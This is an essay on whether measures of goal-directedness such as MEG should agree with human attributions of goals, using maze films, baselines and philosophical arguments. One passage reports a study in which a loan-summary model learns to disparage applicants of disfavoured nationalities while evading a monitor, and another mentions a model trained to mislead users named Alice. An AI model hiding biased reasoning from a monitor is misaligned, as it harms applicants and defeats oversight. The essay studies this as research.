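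A shape's appearance can also influence judgments, as a story about it can. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants seem to attribute goals only to animate or animated things, and 18-month-olds in one study copied a goal-directed act by a person but not by a machine. A plain disc would be safer than the triangle in the original maze, because viewers may take the direction a triangle points as a sign of its goal. The disc should also move alone, since two or more moving shapes look more animate than one.

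Even without a story, viewers bring expectations, and they may suspect that a psychologist would be unlikely to show them a disc with no goal. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds between agent and device. To allow for the difference, researchers could compare log odds and use one constant, the same for every path, to account for the viewers' prior. A second constant could account for caution. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the measure's log odds are 6.9, while a viewer who says 80 per cent has log odds of 1.4, but that viewer may simply dislike giving extreme answers.

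#### A ceiling and some baselines

Disagreement among people limits how well a measure can predict their average ratings. If the average ratings of two random halves of the participants correlate at r, the reliability of the full average is 2r/(1 + r), and a perfect model would correlate with that average at about the square root of its reliability. This ceiling is 0.94 for r = 0.8 and 0.68 for r = 0.3, so a measure that reached 0.6 would fall far short of the first but come close to the second. Each question needs its own ceiling, because it might well be high for ratings of which balloon the disc is after and low for ratings of whether the disc is after anything.

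The average can also hide disagreement between groups of viewers. Some may be sure that a circling disc is patrolling, while others are sure that it is a mechanical toy, so the researchers should fit the measure to each viewer separately as well.

Simple rules should be scored too, because in the studies by Baker and colleagues the heading heuristic and motion cues sometimes matched people's ratings about as well as planning models did. Path efficiency, the shortest possible length divided by the actual length, is an obvious baseline for "how strongly". It ranks at least one pair of the published paths in the opposite order from the agent–device comparison. The straight trip to the magenta balloon has an efficiency of 1 and the roundabout trip to the blue one has an efficiency of 36/66, or 0.55, but the roundabout trip gives about a hundred times higher odds that the triangle is an agent.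 If people are surer of a goal on the straight trip, efficiency predicts their judgments for this pair better than the agent–device comparison does.

The choice of films matters as much as their number. Dubey and colleagues pick environments by expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it. They apply it to planners, but it would also work for finding out which rule viewers follow. A film for which inverse planning and the heading heuristic both give A a probability of 0.98 has no expected information gain. In the 2009 films that stop just past the wall, the heuristic gives A and B equal probability, but viewers favoured A by nearly two to one. If each viewer had to choose one letter, about fifty answers to such a film would give odds of twenty to one against the heuristic.

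### Where people and the measures may part

The table lists paths on which people might disagree with the agent–device comparison, with MEG, or with both. Evidence supports only some of the human answers.

| Path | Agent–device comparison | MEG | Likely human answer | Basis for the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | Well above zero | A toy, a patrol or a search | Guess |
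| Following walls | Device | No lower than for random steps | Perhaps "it wants to avoid walls" | The researchers' own impression |
| Always turning away from one balloon | No such goal on its list | High, or negative if signed | "It is avoiding that one" | Guess |
| Reaching a goal that is hard to miss | Not tested | Low | Less sure of a goal, but no less sure of the effort | Guess |
| Changing goal on the way | Agent, if the prior allows changes | Lower for each single goal | It changed its mind | Known, for dots with lettered goals |
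| Spiralling or dancing | Probably device | Depends on what goals may refer to | The movement is the point | Known for clearly intentional actions, a guess for a disc |

The two measures give different results for circling. On an open floor, a disc circling a block of four squares always has two moves that keep it on the block and two that leave it. The goal of staying on the block rules out leaving but not turning back, so it predicts each step with probability one half, compared with one quarter for random choice. The gain is 0.69 per step out of a possible 1.39. A simple reactive rule predicts the same circling almost perfectly after the disc has gone round a few times, so the agent–device comparison assigns almost no probability to the disc being an agent. Human ratings would show which result, if either, is closer to ordinary judgment.

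Orseau and colleagues say that wall-following seems more agent-like than circling or random steps, and that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Yet their measure gives the random mover a far higher probability of being an agent than the wall-follower. Random steps fit neither the agent nor the device description, so they give little evidence either way, whereas the wall-follower's regularity is strong evidence for a device. MEG can't rank the random mover above the wall-follower, because a perfectly random policy scores zero and no policy scores lower.

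They add that the impression of agency seems to fade once someone describes the behaviour as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An easy test is to tell half of the viewers the rule. If their ratings fall, people make something like the agent–device comparison when given the device description, but don't find that description themselves. Bigelow and Ullman's participants took the program into account when they could see it, which makes a fall more likely.

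When an agent deliberately avoids something, whether a measure agrees with human judgments can depend on how the question is worded. A disc that turns away from the red balloon at every two-way junction scores 0.69 per junction on the unsigned version of MEG for the goal "reach red", and −0.69 on the signed version. Everitt and colleagues call a negative score on their own measure "anti-goal-directedness". If the researcher renames the goal "keep away from red", the signed score becomes positive and the unsigned score stays the same. Viewers would probably answer no to "Is it trying to reach the red balloon?", which fits the signed score, and yes to "Does the red balloon matter to it?", which fits the unsigned score. Baker's experiments on chasing and fleeing give some evidence about how people judge flight from a moving pursuer, but there is none about how they would judge a disc that avoids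 a balloon.

Imagine a room with ten exits, m of which count as home, and a disc that leaves by one of those m. The goal gets easier as m grows, and MEG, which is log(10/m), falls from 2.30 with one such exit to 0.69 with five and 0.11 with nine. People might also see less evidence of a goal as m grows, since a disc moving at random would nearly always get home if nine exits counted. But a viewer already convinced that the disc is going home has no reason to think it is trying less hard because more exits count. If people judge this way, MEG would match the "whether" rating in this room but not the "how strongly" rating.

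Existing human data allow a fairly exact prediction for only one case in the table, the change of goal. For part of Orseau and colleagues' switching path, their measure rules out one balloon but doesn't distinguish among the rest, and it identifies green with certainty only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor. Researchers could pause the film at the same steps and ask viewers which balloon the triangle is after. The measure gives a change of goal a lower probability than viewers seem to. In the earlier example, with A and B as the only goals, one step that is 18 times likelier under B raises B's probability to 0.72 when γ is 0.25, the value that best fits viewers' judgments, but only to 0.32 when γ is 0.05, the value the measure uses by the twentieth step. The measure should therefore detect the new goal about one step later than people do.

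Judgments of spirals are harder to predict. Adults in Schachner and Carey's study took the movement itself to be the goal of a dance, but without a cover story a disc's movement is not clearly intentional, so viewers might call its spiral a malfunction. Showing the film with and without a cover story would show whether viewers need to know that something is an agent before they attribute this kind of goal to it.

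### How much of the agreement is built in

Baker and colleagues' 2009 models and MEG both use a roughly rational planner. If people also assume such a planner when they judge a dot's goal, a measure that uses one will often agree with them about the goal, whether or not it measures goal-directedness well.

At a single two-way fork, a softmax policy gives the chosen route a higher probability the more that route saves over the other one. For any β above zero, ranking the goals by likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by how much the route saves for each goal. If the goals have equal priors, a viewer with a β of 5 and a measure with a β of 0.5 must rank them in the same order. A study that asked only for this ranking would find no disagreement between the two, unless the viewers weren't reasoning about planning at all.

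The test becomes completely circular if the researcher replaces the viewers with an inverse planning model. With equal priors and the same planner and β, the model's posterior and the measure's scores express the same quantity, so a high correlation between them would follow from the arithmetic alone. Such models can stand in for people by extending their answers about which goal an agent is pursuing to many more mazes, but for that question they are also the least independent check on a measure.

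Real viewers would not automatically agree with the measure, because they could judge goals by heading or nearness. The maze experiments showed that people mostly don't, so a new study of the "which" question would largely repeat that finding. From such a study, MacDermott and colleagues could claim only that the policy they derived without using human judgments is close to the one people expect.

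Even on this question, MEG and the benchmark can disagree because of the goal prior. In the infant benchmark, the object and its usual spot predict the first eight trips equally well, so MEG, which has no prior over goals, would score both about the same. The benchmark counts the object as the right answer, and that preference can only come from a prior that favours objects over places.

#### The likelihood

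Existing human data test the likelihood, and they could also help to choose between the two kinds of planner in use, ε-greedy and softmax. Suppose a mover takes the wrong one of two corridors and can't turn back. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to make this mistake when the corridor is 10 units too long as when it is 1 unit too long. For a softmax agent with β = 1, the probabilities are 0.00005 and 0.27. Observers presumably become surer that someone wasn't heading for a goal when his route to it is hugely wasteful than when it is slightly wasteful, which would favour softmax.

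#### The goalless alternative

Ratings of which goal the dot has can't test a measure's choice of goalless alternative, because the alternative cancels when two goals are compared. At the fork in the wall, with β held at 1, going round scored 0.38 for A and −3.33 for B against random choice. Against a reactive rule that goes round nine times in ten, the scores are −0.21 and −3.91. Goal A predicts the movement better than random choice but worse than the reactive rule, yet a viewer's probability for A over B is 0.98 either way. A few dozen ratings of whether the dot had a goal at all might show the researcher which alternative to use.

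#### The best β

MEG chooses the β that best predicts the system being measured. The 2009 models used one β for a whole experiment, so they don't show whether people adjust β to each mover. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a model in which the observer does adjust it. Each agent has its own preferences among the objects and its own efficiency β, and the observer learns both over several trials.

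A test could show viewers several trips by either a careful mover or a sloppy one, then show that mover taking a detour, identical in both cases. If the detour is two units longer than the other route to B but one unit shorter than the other route to A, the probability that the goal is A should be 0.98 for the careful mover (β = 2) and 0.70 for the sloppy one (β = 0.5). Viewers who gave both movers the same rating would not be estimating β separately for each mover.

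Even viewers who fit β may not fit it as MEG does. A mouse that can go in two directions gets MEG's maximum score after a single trip to the cheese. A Bayesian observer who starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives n successes in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), while random choice gives them 1/2ⁿ. After one trip the two probabilities are equal, so she has learned nothing about whether the mouse wants cheese. After five trips the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of a goal, and after ten they are 93 to 1. MEG's score per trip stays the same. People's ratings over one, five and ten trips would show whether they choose the best β or average over many values.

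### What a disagreement would count against

If most viewers judged that the wall-following disc has a goal, while the agent–device comparison gave this a very low probability, there could be several explanations. The measure may be missing a goal that people find natural, since its list contains four balloons but not "avoid walls" or "look around". Viewers may have missed the rule, or understood "trying to do something" as "alive". They may also be comparing the disc's path with random movement, as MEG does. Adding goals to the list would test the first explanation, telling viewers the rule would test the second, and asking about life separately would test the third. The result would count against the measure's choice of alternative only if the disagreement remained after these tests.

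Some mistakes can be detected without human judgments. A score above 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, for example, would mean that they had misjudged the system's abilities. No comparable check exists for the choice of a goalless alternative. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, arguing that every system with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as goal-directed. A reward function that is zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with any behaviour. A further principle is needed to identify the meaningful cases, and the paper holds that the choice of reference point is nearly always arbitrary.

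*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether we can in principle tell agents from non-agents by asking if their behaviour is optimal for some task. It argues that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and that taking the intentional stance is optional. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

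If they are right, the correct answer about the disc depends on a reference point, so a disagreement with viewers can show only that the viewers don't share the measure's reference point, not that the measure is wrong. This weaker result is still useful, because a researcher could fit the same ratings using random choice, reactive rules and straight-line motion in turn as the alternative, and see which comes closest across all the paths. If people compared the wall-follower with random movement and the circling disc with a machine, that would count heavily against any measure with a single fixed alternative.

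## Are human attributions the right standard for goal-directedness?

Whether a measure of goal-directedness should agree with human judgment depends on its purpose. A researcher might want it to capture what people mean when they say that something has a goal, to help predict what a system will do, or to detect when a system is dangerous. An argument for or against treating human judgment as ground truth can hold for one of these purposes but not another.

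### Why trust people's judgments?

Dennett offers the boldest argument for using human attributions as the standard. In the passage of *True Believers* that jbkjr quotes, he says that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. If the same holds for goals, then once people's attributions successfully predict a system's behaviour, there is no further fact about its goals for them to get wrong. People are also good at such predictions. For example, anyone who sees two children pulling at opposite ends of a toy knows roughly what will happen if one of them lets go.

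*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view, which philosophers call interpretationism, to language agents. These are programs that use a language model to choose actions and that keep a written record of their observations and plans. One such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. For an interpretationist, the agent wants to hold the party if that desire makes sense of its behaviour.

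Dennett's test is success in prediction, so his view gives a reason to trust people's forecasts and much less reason to trust their ratings. Suppose a disc turns right whenever it meets a wall. A viewer who thinks it wants to avoid walls might give a probability of one third each to turning left, turning right and going back. Someone who knows the rule expects a right turn nearly every time, so their log score is higher by about log 3, or 1.1 nats, at each wall. The rule is the better description on Dennett's test, no matter how many viewers prefer the goal. If researchers collected forecasts of the disc's next move, they could check them against what it does.

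A more modest argument appeals to the meaning of the word "goal". A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly would score 0.69 per decision on MEG for the goal of keeping the set temperature, while a mouse that finds the cheese four times in five scores 0.19. Hardly anyone would call the thermostat more purposeful than the mouse. Since "goal" means whatever speakers use it to mean, a critic can fairly say that MEG measures something other than goal-directedness.

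Dennett counts thermostats as believers of a minimal kind and sees no sharp line between them and us. But he also explains why their claim to belief is so weak. Little in the device ties it to temperature, because the same mechanism, connected to other sensors and switches, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting is much harder to move to a different task. Ordinary speakers may be responding to this difference, which a score for a single two-way decision leaves out. If so, their disagreement with MEG is useful because it reveals the omission.

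A measurement can be correct even when it conflicts with ordinary judgment. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but a thermometer correctly gives both the same temperature. People had reason to trust thermometers in the first place, though, because the readings agreed with touch in clear cases, such as ice and boiling water. A measure of goal-directedness should likewise rank a woman fetching her keys above a falling stone. The thermostat is not a clear case. McGregor and colleagues list writers who class thermostats as agents and others who insist that they only behave as if they were. Human judgment can therefore show that a measure is wrong about clear cases, but it gives little guidance on disputed ones.

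### Why doubt them?

People see goals too readily. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw moving cardboard shapes as characters, and conversation may prompt such judgments even more strongly than motion does. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an instinctive human tendency to infer mental states in anything that can converse, blames it for misconceptions about large language models, and calls our theory of other minds highly unreliable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that describing such models in terms of goals can be useful, but denies that this usefulness is evidence that they have intentions, a claim that needs independent support.

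An interpretationist would reply that having a goal consists in being interpretable in the right way, so an interpretation that keeps predicting correctly is all the support a goal attribution could have. The two sides disagree about whether a goal is anything more than a pattern in behaviour, and no survey of viewers could settle that. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and they argue that the models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. They look for the beliefs, desires and intentions of ordinary psychology, but part of their evidence comes from research on the models' internals.

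Some apparent mistakes in attributing goals are only about where the goal is. Chris Leong, another commenter on jbkjr's essay, imagines a metal ball that seems like an agent because a magnet controls it. If a person is holding the magnet, a viewer who attributes a goal to the ball has picked the wrong object, but she is right that a goal explains the movement. The same is true of viewers who attribute goals to Heider and Simmel's triangles, because a person moved the cardboard shapes.

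People can also miss goals in unfamiliar systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to grant the loan. The model's developers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Someone reading one summary would have no reason to suspect this, because the pattern appears only across many. Seeing more summaries would help, but people would then be relying mostly on a statistical comparison. Even knowing the pattern, Smith and colleagues cannot say whether the model was concealing its reasons or had merely acquired a reflex.

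Judgments also shift with instructions. In Gershman and colleagues' driving story, people took the number of repeated trips into account when the instructions mentioned habits but ignored it otherwise. This is partly reasonable, because observers should change their minds when they learn something relevant. The objection has more force when an instruction adds no information about the system, such as calling a disc an alien, because the researcher's wording then helps set the standard that the measure has to meet.

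Finally, observers differ in what they know and can work out. Dennett imagines superintelligent Martians who can predict human society from its microphysics and so don't need to treat us as believers, but he argues that they would be missing a real pattern. Charlie Steiner, also commenting on jbkjr's essay, adds that even one person can have several good intentional descriptions, depending on the environment and on what the observer hopes to gain from the model. Once we fix an observer's knowledge and abilities, how well a goal description serves her is objective.

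A benchmark therefore has to specify who its observers are and what they know. Forty adults who have watched ten trips and don't know the program are a reasonable standard for a measure that uses only those trips, but a poor one for a measure that also uses the program.

### What arguments about AI risk need

In his comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah mostly agrees with the essay and accepts the intentional stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency, but he denies that it can be the foundation of an argument that AI is dangerous. His objection does not concern how well people attribute goals.

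Shah starts from the argument for AI risk, which claims that an AI system, once deployed, will behave in a new way that leads to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal. But if "goal-directed" only means that the intentional strategy reliably predicts the system's behaviour, we need a reason to expect the strategy to keep working, since none of the circumstances in which people have seen it work involved human extinction. Shah concludes that someone who equates agency with the intentional stance should also accept that AI risk was never really about agency. The argument then needs other support, such as evidence about how the system works inside, extrapolation from trends, or analysis of what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

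jbkjr concedes that the stance alone cannot make the case, but still wants it as the foundation of the concept, because the worry is that AI systems will fail in ways that look goal-directed to us. On this view, the stance tells us what we are afraid of, and facts about the machinery tell us whether to expect it. Shah answered that he agreed with all of that.

What human ratings can validate depends on what a measure is for. If it is supposed to capture the concept of goal-directedness, agreement with people is close to being the test itself, provided that the people and behaviours are varied enough. If it is supposed to predict behaviour, agreement is indirect evidence, as reliable as people's own forecasts have proved to be. If it is supposed to detect danger, agreement is very weak evidence. A chess program clearly has a goal and harms nobody by winning, while the loan model could do real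 harm even though a reader of its summaries might see no purpose in them.

Researchers would need examples of a dangerous property to test a detector for it. Smith and colleagues argue that we lack examples anyone can confidently label of strategic deception, in which a system systematically causes false beliefs to achieve some outcome. Human raters could not supply these labels just by watching a model's behavior, because they would first have to know its beliefs and goals.

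### Policies with a goal by design

A researcher can avoid human judges by building systems with a goal she has chosen, as MacDermott and colleagues and others have done to check their measures. She can be most certain of the goal when she writes the planner herself, as with the cartoon mouse in Kryven and colleagues' films, which was programmed to search for a treat. Even then, the label can be too broad, as in CliffWorld, where the best policy for a large goal region also suited a narrower goal.

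A researcher who trains a system knows what she rewarded, but the system may have learned something different. Smith and colleagues explain the problem with examples of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, though it doesn't need the toilet, could be doing something like what the opossum does or what the poker player does. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

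Smith and colleagues apply the same distinction to a language model that its developers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. They think this model is more likely carrying out a trained response than trying to make Alice believe anything. A benchmark that treated it as a clear case of a goal to deceive would mislabel it. Asking a model to play a deceitful character doesn't provide a clear case either, because the model may follow the instruction without intending to mislead anyone.

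A similar gap remains when a system is told its goal. Arghal and colleagues told a language model to reach a goal square in grids that offered two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key on 67 per cent of its trips. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent on identical grids without the key. Every step along the key's route was optimal, so a comparison with the best policy counted none of those steps as errors. The model's accuracy per step was even slightly higher with the key present. The researchers conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

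A viewer who watched several of these trips might say that the model wanted the key. A benchmark that accepted only the assigned goal would mark her wrong, although she had noticed something real about the model's behaviour that the assigned goal left out.

### Prediction in new situations

Testing an attribution on behaviour not used to form it suits Dennett's view better than a survey does. A researcher can infer a goal from some trips, move a wall, and check whether the goal still predicts the route. Contrived goals tend to fail this test. For example, the goal of visiting exactly the squares on the old path doesn't predict the new route once a wall blocks that path. MacDermott and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that changing the circumstances may separate a true goal from a spurious one, which predicts behaviour well only in the situations in which it was measured.

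New situations can also distinguish goals that produce the same behavior in one setting. For example, an experimenter can swap a piece of cheese for another to find out whether a mouse wants that particular piece or any cheese. But each swap answers only one question, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that there are many more, such as whether the mouse wants the cheese now or is willing to claim it and eat it later, and whether it wants only one of the ingredients.

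Correctly identifying an agent's goal may also not be enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients as possible healthy, and has learned exactly how often each one works. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one of two levels. The paper describes two models of the world that the AI might have learned, both of which fit all the observations, including the results for each level of blood pressure. The table shows how many patients would do well under each model.

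| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients, under either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| All on the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| All on the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with the second model would choose treatment 0. The models differ over patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, and the old data contain no such patients. Someone who knew the AI's goal but not which model it had would not know which treatment it would choose. If an observer's prediction failed, she might have been wrong about the AI's goal or only about its beliefs.

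The paper proves more general limits for systems that choose the best action according to their own model. If the system knows that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour she has seen. The same is true if the system has adopted some unknown substitute for the goal that she can measure, and she assumes nothing about how the two are related. But in the medical example, she can set weak but useful limits on the AI's choices if she knows that its own notion of health agrees with the official one in at least 90 per cent of the cases that count as healthy. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the possibilities.

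People readily make some attributions that no behavioural test can settle. We might say that a system intends to be fair if, by its own model, the person affected by its decision would have fared equally well had she belonged to another group. The paper shows that such an intention is compatible with any behaviour. A victim of a biased decision might say that the system meant to discriminate, but under this definition nobody could prove her right from its decisions alone.

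Testing in new situations is also hardest where it matters most, because those situations may be ones that nobody should create. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulations in which researchers watch for features such as persistence without attributing goals. They admit that a simulation is informative only to the extent that it resembles real use, and that the way people use AI systems keeps changing.

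### Evidence from inside the system

Looking inside a system could reveal whether it was pursuing a goal when it failed. Arghal and colleagues used their probes to decode the language model's map of the grid before each move, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the errors came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The food-truck model also explains a student's wasted trip by his mistaken beliefs, but it infers those beliefs from his walk, whereas Arghal and colleagues decoded the map from inside the system.

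Part of the 57.9 per cent may be luck. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves will fit even a badly mistaken map. The share was 88 per cent in grids with few walls and 37 per cent in the densest mazes, as one would expect if luck played a part. The map may also not be what guides the model. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity as if the agent or the goal were somewhere else, but this changed its choice of move only when they altered every layer of the network at once. They leave the causal link between map and behaviour as an open question.

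Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a system's goals can be read from its internals. Two systems can pursue cheese through entirely different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse searching for cheese registers only that it is looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

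They grant that their choice of classifier might explain this result, which is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Anyone could have identified a network's task by giving it a few examples, so the information was present in some form, but it is especially hard to find in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the activity of a running model.

The deeper difficulty is deciding which internal state counts as a goal. Dennett, as jbkjr quotes him, thinks that we first find a system for which the intentional strategy works and only then interpret some of its internal states as representations. A state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating behaviour. He also separates the claim that goal descriptions pick out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern inside the system produces the behaviour. Someone can doubt the second claim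 without doubting the first. Researchers who probe for goals also have to identify them by other means first, because they train the probe on labelled cases, and the labels come from behaviour, the system's design or people.

### Norms in place of psychology

McGregor and colleagues ask which attributions are permissible rather than which one is correct. They start from a system's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes about the world, and an event in that environment that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in the imagined environment. Permissibility doesn't depend on the real environment or on the opinions of ordinary observers.

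McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. Any deterministic system even has an attribution under which its policy is the only optimal one. Under this attribution, the system believes it will lose all hope of success as soon as it does anything else. The wall-following disc, for example, would believe that everything depends on turning right. Orseau and colleagues need their penalty on contrived goals because of attributions like this one.

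The norms can also differ from how people would describe a mind. Suppose an agent has just taken a step that succeeds nine times in ten. If it succeeded, it is now in room X, where pressing A would bring a second success. If it failed, it is in room Y, where pressing B would bring a first. It can't tell the rooms apart. One success is enough, so the best policy is to press B. In the simplest account of how its beliefs change, the agent updates as if it had not yet succeeded, so it becomes certain that it is in room Y. An ordinary observer would say that it thinks it is probably in room X but knows that its choice matters only in room Y. The norms also permit that description if success counts only the first time. Both attributions fit everything the agent does, and the norms don't favor either.

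In their strict form, the norms also exclude some of the most natural explanations. When a man used to counter-clockwise doorknobs jammed his office door, Gershman and colleagues' participants mostly attributed it to habit. Under the strict norms, he must have wanted the door to jam or believed that turning the knob that way would open it. McGregor and colleagues can allow for limits such as poor memory by asking whether a policy is the best that an agent with those limits could follow. They have only begun to work this out, and they show that their rule for updating beliefs fails under some memory limits.

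They acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which permissible attribution is better or more natural, although Dennett thought the intentional stance much more productive for some systems than for others. They expect further work on limited agents to provide the answer. People already rank attributions this way, for example when they assume that a hand is reaching for an object rather than for the place where it lies. Human judgments could therefore rank the attributions that the norms permit.

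That ordering would need its own test, because the description people find most natural may not be the one that predicts best. Researchers could start with the grids that contain the useless key. They could ask viewers what the language model wants, derive forecasts from their answers and from the less natural attributions on the list, and compare both sets of forecasts with the model's moves in grids that neither group had used before.
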